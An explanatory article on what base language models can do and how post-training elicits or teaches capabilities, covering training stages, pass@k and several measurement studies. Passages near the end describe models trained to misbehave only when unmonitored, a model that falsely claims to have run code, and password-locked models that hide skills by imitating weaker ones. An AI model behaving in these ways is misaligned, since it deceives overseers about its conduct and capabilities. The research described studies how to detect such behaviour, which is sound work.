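# What a base language model can already do, and what post-training has to bring out or add

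## What a base model is, and how post-training changes it

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build one in two broad phases. In pretraining, they train the network only to predict what comes next in trillions of words of web pages, books and program code. The result is a base model. In post-training, they train the base model further, on far less data, until it works as an assistant that answers questions, carries out instructions and declines some requests. ChatGPT and Claude are post-trained models, and most of their users have never seen the base models they were built from.

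Much of what an assistant can do is already in its base model. For any given ability, post-training may bring out a latent capability, one the base model has but does not show by default (elicitation), or add one the model lacked (teaching). Knowing which is the case helps in judging what people could get a released model to do, since anyone able to prompt it or train it lightly can bring out its latent capabilities. It also helps in deciding where to focus training, because a latent skill may need only a few examples, while an absent one needs new data or much more practice.

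### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside the field, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. During pretraining it does this at each position of a real document, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. Training minimises the sum over positions t of −log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}). Pretraining can use so much text because the correct answer at each position is the next token in the document, so nobody has to label anything.

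A network that scores the next token can also generate text. In a process called sampling, a program draws one token at random according to the network's probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. The network gives each token i a raw score z_i, and the program converts the scores to probabilities proportional to exp(z_i / T), where T is the temperature. If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature 1, they have about 78%, 20% and 2% at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of picking the top token approaches 100%.

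### Why a base model continues a document instead of answering

Suppose someone gives a base model one line: "Write a short letter of apology to a neighbour for a noisy party." Nothing in plain pretraining sets that line apart as a request to the model. It is the opening of some document, and the probabilities depend on how documents with such a line in them tend to go on. At least three continuations are plausible:

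- More requests of the same kind: "Write a short letter of thanks to a teacher. Write a short letter of complaint to a landlord." The line looks like a textbook exercise, and exercises come in lists.
- A forum thread: "Does anyone have a template for this? We had people round on Saturday and the woman downstairs has stopped saying hello." Replies follow, and one of them may contain a usable letter.
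- The letter: "Dear Mrs Hale, I am sorry about the noise on Saturday night." Plenty of web pages print a task and then a sample answer.

Sampling many times from the same line would produce the letter in some samples and more exercises in others. If a base model responds with more exercises, the letter was not the most likely text for that prompt, but the model may still be able to write it.

The best-known way to make the letter more likely without changing the weights is a few-shot prompt, which begins with a few worked examples of the task. Here it would contain three requests, each followed by a finished letter, and then the request about the neighbour, so the obvious continuation is a fourth letter.

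*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3, OpenAI's base model with 175 billion parameters. It compared prompts containing an instruction and no examples (zero-shot), one example (one-shot), or as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3's accuracy was 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The weights were the same throughout, so the whole gain came from the prompt. The gap between zero-shot and few-shot results often widened with model size. Brown and colleagues chose their terms to leave open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training.

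Prefilling is more direct: the user writes the first words of the response and the model continues from there. If the response already begins "Dear Mrs Hale, I am sorry", the list of exercises and the forum thread become very unlikely. Sometimes a word or two is enough to change what kind of text follows, and such a short opening is called a token cue.

### The stages of training

The largest commercial developers publish little about their recipes. The best-documented ones come from teams that release their data and code with the model.

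Pretraining takes most of the computation. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), from a Swiss project, reports pretraining on 15 trillion tokens, about 40% of them from languages other than English. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Institute of Foundation Models, 2026) reports 15.1 trillion for its largest model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took roughly 56 days, about 47 for the base model and 9 for post-training.

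Mid-training keeps the same objective but changes the data. Developers use a smaller, better and more specialised mix, with more mathematics and code, plus question-answer text and often worked reasoning. At this stage they also commonly increase how much text the model can handle at once. Ettinger and colleagues used 100 billion tokens for mid-training, while the largest *K2-Horizon* model was trained on about 1.9 trillion at this stage. People usually call the result a base model, although it has had some preparation for its later use.

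The next step in the standard sequence is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on prompts paired with the responses developers want, written by people or, very often, by other models. Hernández-Cano and colleagues used about four million such pairs, covering conversation, mathematics, code and many languages. The model still learns to predict the next token, though developers usually score only its predictions of the response tokens. Like pretraining, SFT teaches by imitation, but it uses a far narrower kind of document.

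That document has a fixed layout, the chat template. Special tokens mark where each message begins and ends and whether it comes from the user, the assistant or the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). After SFT, the model almost always writes an answer after the assistant marker, so in the apology letter example it rarely produces the forum thread or the list of exercises there. The model also learns to produce the end marker, and the program stops sampling when it appears. Prefilling also works inside the template, with the supplied words placed directly after the assistant marker.

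A base model that has never seen these markers has not learned to use them, and the best time to introduce them is not obvious. When Ettinger and colleagues put them in mid-training data, the resulting base models emitted them during tests, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. With a template that used ordinary text in place of the special tokens, the score was 46.02. Most of the drop to 0 occurred because the test software failed to find the answers, so it is weak evidence of lost mathematical skill. The team introduced the markers only at SFT. The K2 team instead included records of agents working in the chat template in its mid-training data.

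In reinforcement learning from human preferences, the model no longer imitates examples. It generates its own responses, the responses are graded, and training raises the probability of those with good grades. In the classic version, people compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each response a score r, and the modelled probability that people prefer response A to response B is 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)). The language model is then trained to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the reward model and directly raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

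Human judgment now often shapes post-training indirectly. Hernández-Cano and colleagues used an existing reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs that people and AI had curated together. For politically or morally contested prompts, they had another language model grade each response from 1 to 9 against a written charter.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses problems for which a program can check the result, such as a mathematics question with a known answer or a coding task with tests. The data contain no example responses to copy. A common method, which *K2-Horizon* describes in detail, samples a group of attempts at the same problem and gives each attempt an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, and the reward is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the mean is 0.25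 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable. Some tasks use a language model as the checker instead of a strict program. For web-search tasks, *K2-Horizon* used one to judge whether the submitted answer matched the known one.

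The K2 team discards any group in which all attempts get the same reward, because there is nothing to compare. A problem the model never solves therefore contributes nothing to training.

These stages have a usual order, but developers can change it. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists the usual sequence of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The largest *K2-Horizon* model went through reinforcement learning right after mid-training, and SFT came last, to fill gaps found in testing. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes a version of Apertus with reinforcement learning between SFT and DPO, and a version of Olmo 3 with reinforcement learning but no SFT.

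The name of a training stage also doesn't show whether it elicits existing capabilities or teaches new ones. The K2 team describes post-training as "eliciting, refining and adding" capabilities. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) experimented with the writing systems a model can be brought to use. It found that a very light intervention works once pretraining has formed the capacity, while heavier training can work before then by adding what is missing.

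### Many attempts: pass@k

Because sampling is random, one attempt says little about what a model can do. The usual remedy is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a problem on 5% of attempts, the probability that 64 attempts all fail is 0.95^64, or about 0.04, so its pass@64 is about 96%. The model seems unable to solve the problem when judged on a single answer, but it can produce a correct solution. The same arithmetic shows why RLVR has correct answers to reinforce. The K2 team sampled 16 attempts per problem for its scientific reasoning model, and at a 5% success rate, a group of 16 contains at least one correct answer about 56% of the time. At a 0.1% success rate, that drops to under 2%.

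The formula applies to one problem at a time. A benchmark average of 5% could mean that the model has a 5% chance on every problem, which gives the 96% above. It could also mean that the model always solves 5% of the problems and never solves the rest, in which case pass@64 is still 5%. Pass@k can also be high through guessing alone, since random guessing on a four-option multiple-choice question gives a pass@16 of 99%.

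### "Base" is now a matter of degree

GPT-3 was trained on text from before chatbots were common. A base model from 2026 is trained on different text, partly because the web has changed. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages and corrected for the errors of AI-text detectors. They estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, compared with almost none before 2022. The share of AI text in a training set may differ, because the estimate counts pages and developers filter heavily for quality. On the best-connected sites, the estimate is lower, at 11.6%. Much of this text is not conversation, but base models now learn to predict pages that quote or discuss chatbots, along with a lot of prose in the chatbots' style.

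The larger change comes from developers deliberately adding dialogues, instructions and worked reasoning before post-training. About 10 trillion of the pretraining tokens behind the *K2-Horizon* models are synthetic, meaning models or programs produced them, and worked solutions with explicit reasoning make up nearly 17% of the corpus. The pretraining documents include 8.1 million tutoring dialogues between two language models, with the tutor in the user's place and the student in the assistant's. Apertus had instruction data in its last stretch of pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues added instructions and reasoning traces in mid-training to prepare for post-training, and found that the base model's scores improved as well.

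The effect can be large. IFEval tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. After mid-training and before any post-training, the largest *K2-Horizon* model averaged 92.1 on IFEval. Four post-trained models of broadly similar size scored between 91.4 and 94.3. The K2 team warns that its mid-training checkpoints have an advantage over other base models because they have already been trained on conversational and instruction data.

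This makes it harder to tell where a base model's skills came from. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, as relatively clean, but notes that training on other models' outputs cannot be ruled out for newer ones such as Llama and Mistral. If davinci-002 writes the apology letter, it very probably learned to do so by predicting human text. A 2026 base model that writes it at the first attempt, in the tone of a helpful assistant, certainly had that behaviour before post-training, but may have learned it from thousands of answers by earlier assistants. Distinguishing these sources requires the training data, which is available only for fully open models.

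## How elicitation is told apart from teaching

*LIMA* (2023), a paper on fine-tuning with very little data, makes the best-known claim about what post-training does. Its superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". Alignment, the paper's word for post-training, then teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats" to use with people. On this view, a base model can continue a request in many ways, and post-training determines which of them users will see. If that is right, a rather small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant, and *LIMA* used 1,000.

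The hypothesis is hard to test because it doesn't define knowledge, capability or format. If fine-tuning triples a model's mathematics score, a supporter can always say that the model already had the skill. Since 2023, researchers have therefore argued partly about the evidence and partly about how to define these terms so that evidence could contradict the hypothesis.

### Two objections

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, took the hypothesis to imply that performance should level off after a few examples. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. Accuracy P kept rising with the number of examples D, roughly following the power law P ∝ D^(1/b). Under this law, each doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by the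 same factor, though the law must fail before accuracy reaches 100%.

They also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting improved quickly and levelled off by about 100 training examples. Reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling up to the full training set, which was 7,500 examples for GSM8K, the school mathematics problems.

A further experiment compared two copies of Llama-3 8B, one trained on 1,000 general chat examples from *LIMA* and the other on 1,000 examples of the task itself. GPT-4o chose between the two models' answers.

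| Training examples | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K answers preferred | Multi-step question accuracy | Multi-step answers preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 from LIMA | 14.7% | 84.4% | 21% | 20% |
| 1,000 from the task | 46.5% | 0.24% | 36% | 57% |

On mathematics, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was wrong far more often. This casts some doubt on the early evidence for the hypothesis, which relied on similar preference comparisons.

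The results refute the corollary about small example sets, at least for tasks with right and wrong answers, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that pretraining supplies the skill. A thousand worked mathematics problems might teach the model to reason, or they might just be a much better cue for reasoning it could already do. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both readings when they write that models improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively".

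In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Nathan Lambert (2025) accepts part of the superficial alignment hypothesis. He thinks post-training mostly extracts and amplifies valuable behaviours in the base model. He compares it to a Formula 1 season, in which a team starts with a fixed chassis and engine and gains most of its speed by improving everything around them. His team raised the average test score of its OLMoE Instruct model from 35 to 48 while leaving most of pretraining unchanged. But he rejects the word "superficial", because reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can get a base model to write out long chains of reasoning and score higher on a range of reasoning tests, which is much more than a change of style.

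Lambert's main argument for elicitation is efficiency. Developers once fine-tuned models on as many as 14.3 million worked mathematics examples, and reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems now produces better results. But counting problems understates how much feedback the model gets from reinforcement learning. With 5,000 problems and 16 attempts at each, it gets 80,000 right-or-wrong grades, each carrying up to one bit of information. Lambert also counts mid-training as part of post-training, and he concedes that the hardest part is knowing when a skill is entirely new.

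### The length of the shortest program

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the undefined words with a length in bits. A task T consists of a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. Its complexity at performance δ, given a model with weights θ, is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score when it can use the model:

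C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P, using θ) ≥ δ }.

A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems without a model would presumably be very long, because it would have to parse English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic. With a good base model, the program might be short. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many useful tasks need a long program without the model but only a short one with it. The definition sets no cut-off for "short", so whether a task qualifies is a matter of degree, and it also depends on the score required.

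Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so the team looked for short ones. Any program that works puts an upper bound on the complexity. They built programs in three ways:

- Prompts: the program stores a few-shot prompt, sometimes with an explanation of the task, and puts it in front of every question.
- Data: the program stores training examples, fine-tunes the model on them and then runs it.
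- Adapters: the program stores a small set of extra weights, trained beforehand, and attaches them to the model. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen network.

The program uses the language model itself to compress stored text, so text the model predicts well adds few bits to the program's length. The Python libraries and the work of finding the program don't count toward that length, so an adapter trained on 395,000 mathematics examples adds only the size of its own weights.

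On GSM8K, the three base models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. At least 2,832 of those bits are the Python script, which leaves at most 1,526 for information about mathematics. For translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's score from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. That model's pretraining data came to about 24 terabytes. Prompts gave the best results for the shortest programs, stored data for mid-length ones, and adapters for the longest.

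These figures also explain much of the disagreement with Raghavendra and colleagues. A program of about 150 kilobytes, the size of one photograph, took Olmo3-32B to 78.4%, and much larger programs hardly improved on that. Because the last part of the score takes a much larger program than the rest, whether a few examples "suffice" depends on the chosen δ.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared models before and after post-training. Before post-training, Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, 67.6%. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. Before post-training, SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, levelled off only at about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of the whole model. They conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it easy to access.

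All the lengths are upper bounds, since someone may find shorter programs. The post-training of both models included the training data for GSM8K and for IFEval, the instruction-following test, which could account for part of the drop. The "pre-trained" checkpoints date from before mid-training, so the comparison covers mid-training as well as post-training.

A drop in complexity can't by itself distinguish elicitation from teaching. If post-training had taught the model arithmetic from nothing, a short program would also be enough afterwards. The informative number is the complexity before post-training, which for Olmo3-7B was 5 million bits, or about 625 kilobytes. That is tiny next to the pretraining data, but much more than a hint about format.

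### Counting the bits that training puts in

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure the fine-tuning process itself. If a model gives the correct label a probability p, the label costs −log₂ p bits: one bit at 50%, about 0.1 bits at 93%. The method takes the model through the training examples in order and records the cost of each label just before the model trains on it. It then subtracts what the finished model would pay for the same number of fresh examples:

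EDL = Σ ℓ(θ_{i−1}; x_i, y_i) − n · L_test(θ*), summing over i = 1 to n.

ℓ is the model's loss on label i after training on the previous i − 1 examples, and L_test(θ*) is the final model's average loss on test examples. EDL stands for excess description length. One way to picture it is with two people who start with identical copies of a model, only one of whom has the labels. She sends the labels one at a time, compressing each with the current model, and both train their copies on each label as it arrives. The sum is the total length of her transmission. The subtracted part is what the final model still can't predict, and the remainder is what it has absorbed.

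Suppose two fine-tuning runs each use 1,000 examples, and in both the model's loss per label falls from 1.0 bit to 0.1 bits. Comparing the model before and after training would show no difference between the runs.

In the first run, the first label takes 1.0 bit to encode and every later one takes 0.1. Only the first label is above the final rate, so the EDL is 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9 bits. One example was enough, as expected for elicitation. In the second run, the bits per label fall in a straight line from 1.0 to 0.1. The average is 0.55 bits, so the EDL is about 1,000 × (0.55 − 0.1) = 450 bits. Both runs improve by the same amount, but the second takes 500 times as much information.

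Donoway and colleagues point out that "What is 2 + 2?" has several correct responses, including "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2". If a model can already produce all of them, one example can have a large effect because it only has to show which one the task calls for.

The two cases also behave differently as the training set grows. In the first run the total stays at 0.9 bits however many examples follow, so EDL per example falls steadily, from 0.09 bits with 10 examples to 0.0009 with 1,000. For teaching, the paper uses a simple model in which a skill is made up of K separate concepts. The learner has to see each concept at least once, and knowing it saves Δ bits on every later example of it. This gives approximately

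EDL / n = (KΔ / n) · [1 − (1 + n/K) · e^(−n/K)].

With 100 concepts and a saving of 1 bit each, EDL per example is about 0.05 bits after 10 examples, 0.30 after 179 and 0.10 after 1,000. It rises while the learner is learning missing concepts and falls once most new examples repeat concepts it has already seen. A rise followed by a fall therefore suggests teaching, while a steady fall suggests elicitation.

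A low EDL is a sign of elicitation only when it comes with a large improvement. Training on random labels also gives an EDL near zero, because the model learns nothing that carries over to the test set. Learning the answer format can distort the early part of the curve, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that carry the answer. The EDL also depends on the training method. A very low learning rate spreads the same improvement over more examples, which makes the skill look more as if it was taught. So far the theory covers supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning.

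A companion paper, *Bits That Count* (ICML 2026), tests these predictions on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large fraction of a model's maximum performance. The predicted curves appeared in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and in a model pretrained only on simple children's stories.

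The most convincing test is an intervention, because the experimenters controlled what the model already knew. They taught a model a skill, such as multiplication in operator notation, then measured a task that depended on it. This preparation changed the curve from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern and cut the information needed by a factor of about 10 to 100. The EDL fell to nearly zero when they randomly shuffled the labels, as it should.

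Adapters started to lag behind full fine-tuning once they had to absorb about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter for elicitation, and more than 1 bit per parameter for teaching. Donoway and colleagues don't yet have a theory that explains these values.

### What a model can already reach

Both of these measures count information, whereas Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, look at the model's outputs. They call the set of behaviours a model can practically produce its accessible support. Post-training is elicitation if it changes the probabilities of behaviours within this set, and creation, their word for teaching, if it enlarges the set.

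The word "practically" is needed because a language model gives almost every string of tokens some probability above zero, so in the strict sense a base model can already output the proof of any theorem. Li and Liu therefore define reach relative to a budget for sampling, search and training. Some behaviours appear in ordinary use, and others are rare but appear with enough samples. A third group lies behind what they call barriers. These behaviours require a chain of unlikely intermediate steps, as in a long proof or a task with many tool calls, and ordinary sampling almost always fails partway through.

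Reweighting can look like creation from the outside. Let β be the strength of the usual penalty in reinforcement learning for moving away from the base model. For two responses a and b with rewards R_a and R_b, the best possible outcome satisfies

log [q(a) / q(b)] = log [p₀(a) / p₀(b)] + (R_a − R_b) / β,

where p₀ is the base model's probability, q is the probability after training, and the logarithms are natural. Suppose a correct answer starts out 1,000 times less likely than a popular wrong one, and being correct is worth one extra point of reward. At β = 0.2 the wrong answer stays ahead, by a factor of about 7. At β = 0.1 the correct one is 22 times as likely. A benchmark would show a sudden jump, though training has only moved probability between two responses that the base model could already give.

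Li and Liu argue more broadly that whether training elicits or teaches depends on where the candidate responses come from, not on the name of the method. If the examples come from a stronger model or a long search, SFT can pass on behaviour that the base model would never have produced, despite its reputation as mere imitation. Reinforcement learning is known for discovery, but with a strong penalty it mostly amplifies what the base model already does. Getting past a barrier requires changing how the model generates its attempts, for example through search, rewards for intermediate steps, or tools that bring in outside information.

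This definition fits how people usually talk about capabilities, but it is the loosest of the three. Li and Liu describe accessible support as a diagnostic concept with no unique measure. A model that solves a problem on 0.1% of attempts will almost certainly fail in 16 tries, but it has more than a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 5,000. Whether training on that problem elicits a capability or creates one therefore depends on how many attempts one allows, and much of the dispute over reinforcement learning and pass@k is about this choice.

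### Training very few parameters

If elicitation takes little information, it should work even when only a few parameters can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, an earlier paper by Donoway and others, froze nearly all of a model's weights and fine-tuned a small random selection. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training several thousand to several tens of thousands recovered 95%. The recovered share follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the number of trained parameters grows, and this held across task formats, model families and model sizes.

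Storing 100 parameters at 16 bits each takes 1,600 bits, plus a short random seed to record which parameters they were. Vergara-Browne and colleagues would call this an adapter program of a few hundred bytes. Their own adapters were always the longest programs, so some of their upper bounds may be far too high. The 50% is the best case, however, and a task that had to be taught should need many more parameters.

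In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used this idea to test for concealed behaviour. They trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody was reviewing the responses. One did not mention obvious dangers in a user's plan. Each had a matching control model that always behaved well. Ten prompting attacks, including prefilled responses, did not distinguish the two groups. They then fine-tuned all the models on 450 blatant examples of the bad behaviour, updating only 5% of the parameters. In all five pairs, the model with the hidden behaviour picked it up faster than its control.

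The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes falsely claims to have run code, but only on unusual prompts. Training 5% of an adapter's parameters brought this behaviour to 64% of the level produced by training the whole adapter. Two comparison behaviours, lashing out at the user and recommending hard drugs, stayed at zero.

The test worked best when training changed between 3% and 25% of the model's parameters. With too few, the models learned nothing. With all of them, the difference between elicitation and teaching disappeared, because full fine-tuning teaches a new behaviour about as well as it brings out an old one. Kane and colleagues have not measured how often the test gives false alarms or misses something, and it works only if the auditor already has examples of the behaviour. The test also concerns tendencies more than skills, since a model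 that never insults users can still write an insult.

### Skills hidden on purpose

Nobody knows for certain which skills an ordinary base model already has. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by hiding a skill themselves. They trained a model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For programming, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters imitated the poor answers of one with 1 billion when prompted without the password. They then tried to recover the good answers without using the password.

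For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Demonstrations in one subject also unlocked performance in others, even when each subject had its own password. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, needed a few hundred examples. The likely reason, consistent with the information view, is that a whole program shows a great deal about how good the answers should be, while a choice among four options carries at most two bits if the model starts with no preference, and is easy to memorise.

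The quality of the demonstrations also mattered. When a weaker model wrote them, the locked model ended up performing better than the weaker model but worse than it would have with the password. Someone who uses mediocre demonstrations could therefore underestimate what a model can do.

Reinforcement learning with no demonstrations, only a check of correctness, also recovered most of the hidden performance in programming. It did much worse in mathematics when the locked model was imitating a model that was very bad at mathematics, because the locked model gave too few correct answers to reinforce. Reinforcement learning can therefore miss a skill that one demonstration would reveal, so its failure is poor evidence that the skill is absent.

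How far this applies to naturally hidden skills is uncertain. A locked model may contain a simple switch that is easy to flip, and its hidden skill is unusually prominent because the experimenters had just trained it in. The team tested part of this concern on very small models trained with the lock from the start. Unlocking them took two to four times as much data, which was still a small amount.

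### Where the definitions give different verdicts

The definitions agree in clear cases. If three sample letters in a prompt get a base model to write a fourth, the program is short, the model would absorb few bits in fine-tuning, and the letter already appears among its samples. Getting the model to write a language that was missing from pretraining would take a long program and a lot of information, and no realistic amount of sampling would produce it. The definitions can disagree when a skill depends on a small but essential fact, is arbitrary, or takes a lot of computation.

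Suppose a model can carry out a decryption procedure but doesn't have the 128-bit key. A very short program can supply the key, so the adaptation is superficial by task complexity. It is creation by accessible support, because without the key the model would practically never produce the text of a long message. Greenblatt and colleagues would also call it creation. They say a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, but they exclude prompts that supply the capability, such as a translation prompt that includes a French–English dictionary.

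Now suppose that fine-tuning makes a model memorise 1,000 random six-digit codes, one for each of 1,000 names. Each code takes about 20 bits, so a program that reproduces them all needs about 20,000 bits. Before fine-tuning, the model had a one-in-a-million chance of guessing any given code. This is therefore teaching under both definitions. The EDL is large if the test set uses the same 1,000 names, but about zero if it uses names that were not in training, because learning some random codes doesn't help the model predict others. EDL measures what generalises, so it can miss the teaching of isolated facts.

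The definitions also differ in how they treat computation, because task complexity puts no limit on running time. Suppose a model writes a correct program on 0.1% of attempts at a task that comes with automatic tests. The task counts as simple given the model, because "keep sampling until the tests pass" is a very short program. (With unlimited time, a program could even try every possible string, so the task would count as simple without the model too.) Accessible support leads to the opposite conclusion if only 16 attempts are allowed.

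The definitions also differ on skills that ten training examples would bring out but no reasonable prompt would. These skills count as elicited under both task complexity and EDL. Under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, the model does not possess them, because the definition covers only skills that some reasonable prompt could bring out, whether or not anyone has found that prompt. Their definition is more useful when people can only prompt the model through a company's interface. Once the weights are public, anyone can train the model on the ten examples, so the number of bits needed to bring out a skill is a better guide to what people will get out of the model.

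## Factual knowledge and the limits on recalling it

A model may answer a factual question wrongly because it never learned the fact, or because the fact is in its weights but the question fails to bring it out. Elicitation can help only in the second case, and an ordinary test score doesn't distinguish the two.

### Stored but not recalled

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated the two causes in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One example is the club where the band Oasis first played. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to the fact, then had it either finish the sentence or answer a question. They counted the fact as encoded if the model got either task right more than half the time. They counted it as known only if the model also passed four questions without the passage, two that asked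 for the club in different words and two that asked for the band.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models at the time, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% when answering directly. When they reasoned before answering, they still failed to recall 11–12%. In small models, unencoded facts are the larger problem. Google's Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion.

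Part of the gap between encoding and knowing follows from the definitions, since a fact needs only one success to count as encoded but four to count as known. The passage may also contain clues to the answer. The pattern of failures is better evidence of limits on recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% and 63.3% of those encoded facts, respectively, a much larger difference. GPT-5 did worse when a question reversed the order in the source text (74% against 82.9%), but reversed questions were no harder for the models as multiple choice.

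Reasoning before answering let the reasoning models recover 40–65% of the encoded facts they had missed, but at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. A question about where a band first played requires little inference, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that the reasoning mainly helps retrieval. Most of these models had full post-training, which evidently leaves many recall failures uncorrected.

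### Why the training text has to vary

To see how such failures arise, researchers need to control all of a model's training data. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people. The biographies gave facts such as birth date, birth city, university and employer. Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned the models on questions about half the people and tested them on questions about the other half, whose biographies had also been in the original training data.

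Models trained on one biography per person, with the sentences in a fixed order, memorised the text but answered almost none of the test questions. Larger models, longer pretraining and different fine-tuning settings didn't help. Accuracy rose sharply when each person had several differently worded biographies, or when the sentence order varied. Varying the biographies of only some people also improved answers about the others.

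The explanation came from probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a fact from the network's internal activity. When the text varied, a probe could predict a person's facts from the activity at the tokens of the name. Without variation, the information was spread over the other words of the biography. For example, a model could learn to predict the birth city partly from the birth date in the sentence before, but a question that gives only the name lacks that cue.

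Accuracy also depended on when the model saw the questions. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions about half the people into pretraining, accuracy on questions about the other half reached 86.6%, even with only one biography per person. The question-answer text that developers now add before post-training may therefore help the model recall facts from other documents, besides preparing it for conversation.

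### Learning how to retrieve

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated learning a fact from learning to answer a particular kind of prompt. They trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small base model, on 1,000 invented countries and their capitals. One copy was trained only on statements ("The capital of A is B."), and the other on the same facts in five forms, including questions, dialogue and entries such as "Capital of A: B." They then trained both copies identically on 1,000 new countries, using only statements. The table gives each copy's accuracy on a sample of the new facts.

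| Prompt | Statements only in stage one | Five forms in stage one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

Since the second stage was identical, the difference must come from training before either copy was trained on the new facts. Four times as much training in the second stage left the 0.0% unchanged. The first stage still helped when it used incorrect capitals (63.9% on the "- Capital of X:" prompt) or currencies instead of capitals (90.0%), which means much of what carried over did not depend on the facts themselves. The last row shows that five forms don't cover every wording.

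The failure comes from the model's state just before the answer. At each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, that later layers use. In the statement-only copy, Jang and colleagues replaced the last hidden state of the failing "- Capital of X:" prompt with the one from "The capital of X is". Accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. The opposite swap cut accuracy on the statement prompt from 99.7% to 2.3%. A state from a prompt about another country worked almost as well, at 95.1%, so the transplanted state can't have supplied the answer. Much of the effect came from the last word, since ending the failing prompt with "is" instead of a colon raised accuracy to 94.8%.

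They also shifted this state towards the states that other kinds of prompt produce during the second training stage, without changing the training sentences. After this training, the model answered "The capital of X:" correctly 94.3% of the time with no intervention, up from 2.4%. A random shift of the same size gave 10.0%.

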